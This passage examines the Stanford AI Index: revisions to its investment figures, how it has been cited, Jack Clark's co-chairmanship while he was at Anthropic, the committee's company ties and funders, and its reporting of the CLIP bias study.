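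Two things could explain the extra $32 billion. The data partner, NetBase Quid, updates its profiles of more than six million companies every week, according to Stanford HAI, so deals that came to light late could have raised the total for 2021. Quid may also have started to count more companies as AI companies. The category was wide by 2022, when it included the year's largest single investment, $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars. The headline figures don't show how much each contributed.

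An official who cited $93.5 billion for 2021 in 2022 was quoting the Index correctly, but by the following spring a revision had shown that figure to be about a quarter too low. Comparing it with the next edition's $91.9 billion would have been a more serious mistake, because it would have wrongly suggested that investment was steady. The same risk applies to national figures. American investment appears to fall by 10% between the two editions, from $52.9 billion to $47.4 billion, but the real fall was probably larger if Quid also revised the American total for 2021 upwards. It is safer to take both years from the newest edition and to name that edition.

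### Citation and influence

In 2024, Stanford HAI claimed that the Index was now recognised as a credible source, citing as evidence that "high-level policymakers" in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had referred to it. The 2024 edition's introduction names three newspapers that cited earlier editions but no policymaker or official document, so the claim about policymakers is hard to check.

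Some official bodies did use the Index. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which follows governments' AI policies, hosts a copy of the 2021 policy chapter. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which independent experts wrote with the backing of some thirty governments, cites the Index. These two examples make the claim of an official readership believable, but they can't show that the readership grew, and neither is a government decision. The OECD observatory also contributed to the Index, as a source for the 2021 summaries of national strategies and as a data partner in 2023.

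Citation is weak evidence of influence. It shows only that a writer found a figure convenient and trusted it enough to use it. Showing influence would require a decision that would have gone differently without the figure, such as ministers raising a research budget after seeing how far their country lagged. Some citations could not meet that test even in principle. The Index took its total for American civilian research from a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, so an American official who cites the Index for that number is repeating the government's own figure.

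## An AI company co-founder as co-chair

For most of the time that he and Perrault co-chaired the AI Index's steering committee, Clark was also building Anthropic, a company that the Index measured. He co-founded Anthropic and ran its policy work while helping to decide how Stanford reported on AI companies, their products and the laws that governments were writing for them.

### What Stanford HAI disclosed

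The *2021 AI Index Report* lists Clark's affiliations as "OECD, GPAI". GPAI is the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that, like the OECD, used him as an outside expert. He had already left OpenAI, and Anthropic did not announce itself until May 2021, two months after the report came out. The entry was accurate but omitted that Clark had spent 2020, the year most of the data describe, working for one of the companies in the report. From 2022 onwards, Stanford HAI listed him as "Anthropic, OECD".

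Other committee members had company ties too. The table counts everyone, co-chairs included, whose listed affiliations name a company.

| Edition | Listed with a company | Companies | Clark's chapter credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 of 11 | McKinsey, AI21 Labs | no lists by chapter |
| 2022 | 4 of 9 | Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs | all 5 |
| 2023 | 4 of 11 | Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs | all 8 |
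| 2024 | 5 of 11 | Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs, JPMorgan Chase | 2 of 9 |

James Manyika moved from McKinsey to Google between the first two editions. Yoav Shoham was also at AI21 Labs, which develops language models, and Juan Carlos Niebles was at both Stanford and the software company Salesforce. Terah Lyons represented the non-profit Partnership on AI in 2021 and was at the bank JPMorgan Chase by 2024.

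### Who paid

The editions show their funders' logos but not how much each gave. In their 2020 paper on measurement, Mishra and colleagues named the sponsors as McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, AI21 Labs and PwC. McKinsey, OpenAI and AI21 Labs each had someone on the Index's committee at the time. By the last joint edition, the funders were Google, OpenAI, Quid, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, according to the edition's web page (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report*, 2024). Anthropic is on neither list. Quid also supplied the investment figures.

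Open Philanthropy granted the AI Index $78,000 in September 2021 through its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It noted in *Stanford University — AI Index* (2021) that the Index collects data relevant to safety and ethics. The money may have helped the ethics chapter grow the following spring, but readers had already asked for more ethics data in 2020.

There is some evidence that funders didn't control the contents. Google sponsored the Index in 2020, but the highlights of the March 2021 edition listed Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru among the year's five most covered news topics on AI ethics. Gebru had been a panellist at the Index's workshop in 2019.

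In *On Independence and Influence* (2019), John Etchemendy, then co-director of Stanford HAI and a member of the Index's committee throughout the joint term, promised that no outside entity would set the institute's research agenda or decide what it published. He also wrote that the institute sought money from five kinds of source so as not to depend on any one. The promise is about donors and doesn't cover Clark, who held a post inside the project. The Index does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest rule for committee members, such as one on whether they should stay out of chapters that assess their employers, though Stanford may have had an unpublished one.

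### Two committee members who joined Anthropic

Two of the nine ordinary members in 2021, Deep Ganguli and Michael Sellitto, later joined Clark's company. Both had helped set up Stanford HAI.

Ganguli, its founding research director, writes on his website that he started and leads Anthropic's societal impacts team. He does not say when he joined, but he had left the Index's committee by March 2022. Field (2025), in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, reports that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 alarmed him in May 2020. Clark, a friend, wanted to hire him to make sure AI "interacts positively with people", according to Briefly's *The nine people trying to stop AI from ruining the world*, a summary of Field's article.

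Sellitto was the institute's founding deputy director and first employee. According to CNAS's *Michael Sellitto*, he was instrumental in "establishing HAI's global reputation among policymakers". He was still on the committee in March 2022, when Stanford HAI also credited him on the policy chapter, but had left by the next edition. He became Anthropic's head of global affairs. The Org's *Michael Sellitto*, an entry on a website of company organisation charts, dates his start at the company to June 2022, which is weak evidence but fits the committee lists. SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a conference biography, places him there by December 2023.

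Anthropic does not appear to have ever held more than one seat on the committee, but by the end of 2023 it employed three of the eleven people who had overseen the 2021 edition. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges all three, and draws on a million conversations to compare how people in more than 150 countries use Claude. Its title includes the company's name, so readers can tell that the index is not neutral.

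### The concern and the reply

Clark and Mishra had written, with others, a good account of why the choice of measures matters. They observed that benchmarks had driven technical progress as well as measured it, because researchers compete on the tests that others watch. At their workshop, Christopher Potts pointed out that comparisons between AI and people often underestimate people, and that systems with high scores on a narrow task often fail when someone alters the examples slightly. A report can therefore mislead policymakers even if all its figures are correct.

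The opening of the 2024 co-chairs' letter is open to that objection. Perrault and Clark wrote that AI systems "routinely exceed human performance on standard benchmarks", which is the kind of comparison Potts had warned about. But the letter was not simply promotional, as they also wrote that AI could not reliably deal with facts or perform complex reasoning. Those limits applied in early 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several models match or beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics.

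A second worry is that the title gave Clark added standing outside Stanford. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced him as co-chair of the AI Index at Stanford HAI and a former policy director of OpenAI, without mentioning Anthropic. The omission is probably less serious than it looks. CNAS may have written the undated biography before Anthropic was public, since it gives his newsletter more than ten thousand readers, while other biographies give 25,000. The technology think tank ITIF named both his AI Index and Anthropic roles, and the OECD listed him as "AI Index; Anthropic" for an event in 2022. Officials could usually see whom he worked for, but they also saw a Stanford title, which most companies' policy chiefs don't have.

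The Index publishes the data behind its charts, so outsiders can catch a false figure, but they are less likely to notice a measure that the committee left out. Stanford staff edited every edition, but until 2024 the ethics chapters came from company researchers: Helen Ngo of Cohere and Ellie Sakhaee of Microsoft in 2022, and Ngo again in 2023, by then at Hugging Face, an AI platform. Anka Reuel, who took over in 2024, was at Stanford.

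The mixed committee was a better safeguard against favouritism towards one company than towards the industry as a whole. Members from Google and AI21 Labs, which compete with Anthropic, would have had reason to object if the report had favoured Anthropic, but less reason to object to anything that suited AI companies in general. Etchemendy had promised to represent companies "alongside those who are critical of the industry", yet no member's listed affiliation from 2022 to 2024 was a campaigning or civil-society group.

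Clark's expertise is probably the best argument for including him at all. Developers keep much of what they know about their models to themselves, so an academic committee without anyone from a leading laboratory would have understood less of what it was measuring. But this is a stronger argument for consulting him than for making him co-chair.

### How the reports treat Anthropic

Clark's credits fell sharply in 2024, but he was still credited on the technical performance and responsible AI chapters. His position was most awkward there, because those chapters compare Anthropic's models with their rivals. Stanford HAI credited nine people on the responsible AI chapter, and Clark is the only one whom the edition's staff and committee lists connect to an AI company. However, these were also the subjects he knew best, and a credit may mean only a few comments on a draft.

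The chapter did not obviously favour Anthropic. Stanford HAI included the chapter's finding about developers' inconsistent safety tests in the edition's ten takeaways, and named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the developers.

Other passages were more favorable to Anthropic. In their letter that year, the co-chairs described GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 as "impressively multimodal", meaning that they handle more than text. Anthropic had released Claude 3 only the month before, so Clark was co-signing praise for his own company's new product. He may not have written the sentence, since the credits for the introduction name Perrault and three Stanford colleagues but not him. He is credited on the technical chapter, which reported that closed models, the kind Anthropic sells, beat open ones by a median of 24.2% on ten selected benchmarks, and that the gap mattered for policy debates. The result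 may well have been right for the systems of 2023, but a published rule on when to stand aside would have been useful here.

The team copy-edited that edition with ChatGPT, made by a funder, and Claude, made by a co-chair's company. The edition also assessed models from both firms. A copy-editing tool can soften a criticism, though there is no sign that either did. In 2026, after Clark's term had ended, the team again used both tools for editing, and used Google's Gemini for the images.

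The AI Index could be biased in Anthropic's favour even when it criticises the industry. Anthropic tells governments that AI is becoming powerful quickly and that safety work lags behind, so criticism along those lines may suit it. In their letter to Stanford HAI's 2023 edition, Clark and Perrault warned that "a small set of private sector actors" increasingly defined AI. The figures supported them, with industry producing 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academia producing three. Clark deserves credit for signing a warning that applied to his own company, but it is poor evidence of neutrality because one would also expect Anthropic's head of policy to hold that view.

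These themes persisted after Clark stepped down as co-chair and stopped contributing. Stanford HAI credited him on no chapter in 2026, but that edition's takeaways still include industry's share of notable models, now above 90%, and the failure of responsible AI to keep pace with capability. Another takeaway is that Anthropic's best model is 2.7% ahead of its closest Chinese rival. This suggests that the themes came from the data and from a wider group than Clark alone, though the evidence is limited because Perrault was still co-chair and Clark was still a member.

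### The CLIP study

Clark's research overlaps most clearly with the Index in the 2022 ethics chapter. Ngo and Sakhaee devoted a three-page feature to biases in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and drew much of it from *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). Clark was the paper's third author and gave his affiliation as the AI Index, with a note that he had done the work at OpenAI.

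CLIP lets users define their own categories in ordinary words, and the researchers tested it with offensive ones. They gave it 10,000 photographs of faces and added labels such as "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal" to the usual ones for race and gender. CLIP put 4.9% of all the faces into a non-human category. The rate was highest for Black faces, at 14.4%, followed by Indian faces, at 7.6%.

Small changes to the labels greatly altered the results. Adding the label "child" cut the share of people aged 10 to 19 whom CLIP put into a criminal or non-human category from 29.5% to 14.7%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a model with higher accuracy on a standard test is not necessarily better to release, since such tests miss harms that depend on how people use the model.

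There was a good case for including this work, as it was one of the few studies of bias in a new kind of model. It was also unflattering to OpenAI, which had employed Clark and sponsored the Index. It comes first in the chapter's reference list only because the list is alphabetical. Ngo and Sakhaee also cited a paper on AI21 Labs' language model that Shoham, another committee member, had co-written. In a field this small, a committee of active researchers will sometimes oversee reports on its members' work.

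The chapter exaggerated the result, however. Its highlights said CLIP misclassified Black people as non-human at "over twice the rate of any other race", but the figure in the study was 1.9 times. OpenAI was a competitor of Anthropic by March 2022, so the mistake happened to favour Clark's company, but it looks like careless rounding. A co-author of the study sat on the committee and was well placed to catch it.

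### Who objected

Clark's chairmanship seems to have drawn no published criticism. Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith criticized the Index's choice of measures, but they were writing about the 2019 edition, which listed Shoham as chair. People who knew the project may have trusted it, or it may just be that few readers look at the committee page.

The best-known attack on Clark concerned Anthropic's lobbying rather than the AI Index, and came eighteen months after his last edition as co-chair. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded to an essay of Clark's by accusing him of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the charge was that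 Anthropic talked about safety for commercial advantage.

Clark's answer to that view, in the essay itself, is that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that developers are growing very powerful systems without fully understanding them. By Albergotti's account, Sacks sees gradual progress and healthy competition, while Clark thinks it is too early to say so because AI may learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. Albergotti judged that Clark meant what he said. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti cites, accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but argued that the company still benefits from presenting safety as a problem. The same distinction applies to the Index, because a co-chair can choose measures in good faith that still support his employer's case.

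### The succession

Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, replaced Clark as co-chair alongside Perrault for the 2025 edition. Stanford HAI doesn't appear to have given a reason. Clark stayed on the committee as an ordinary member. In January 2026, Stanford HAI added six people to the committee, none of them from an AI company, and counted Clark among the continuing members. The 2026 edition lists eighteen members, including the same five people with company ties who were among the eleven members in 2024.

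By November 2026, Stanford HAI's staff page listed Clark as the committee's only emeritus member and no longer included Perrault. It gave no company for Shoham, Niebles or Lyons, whom the April edition had listed with AI21 Labs, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase, although some of them may have left those companies by then. Gil had a new co-chair, Silvio Savarese, who was also chair-elect. Savarese was an adjunct professor at Stanford and the chief scientist of Salesforce's research division.
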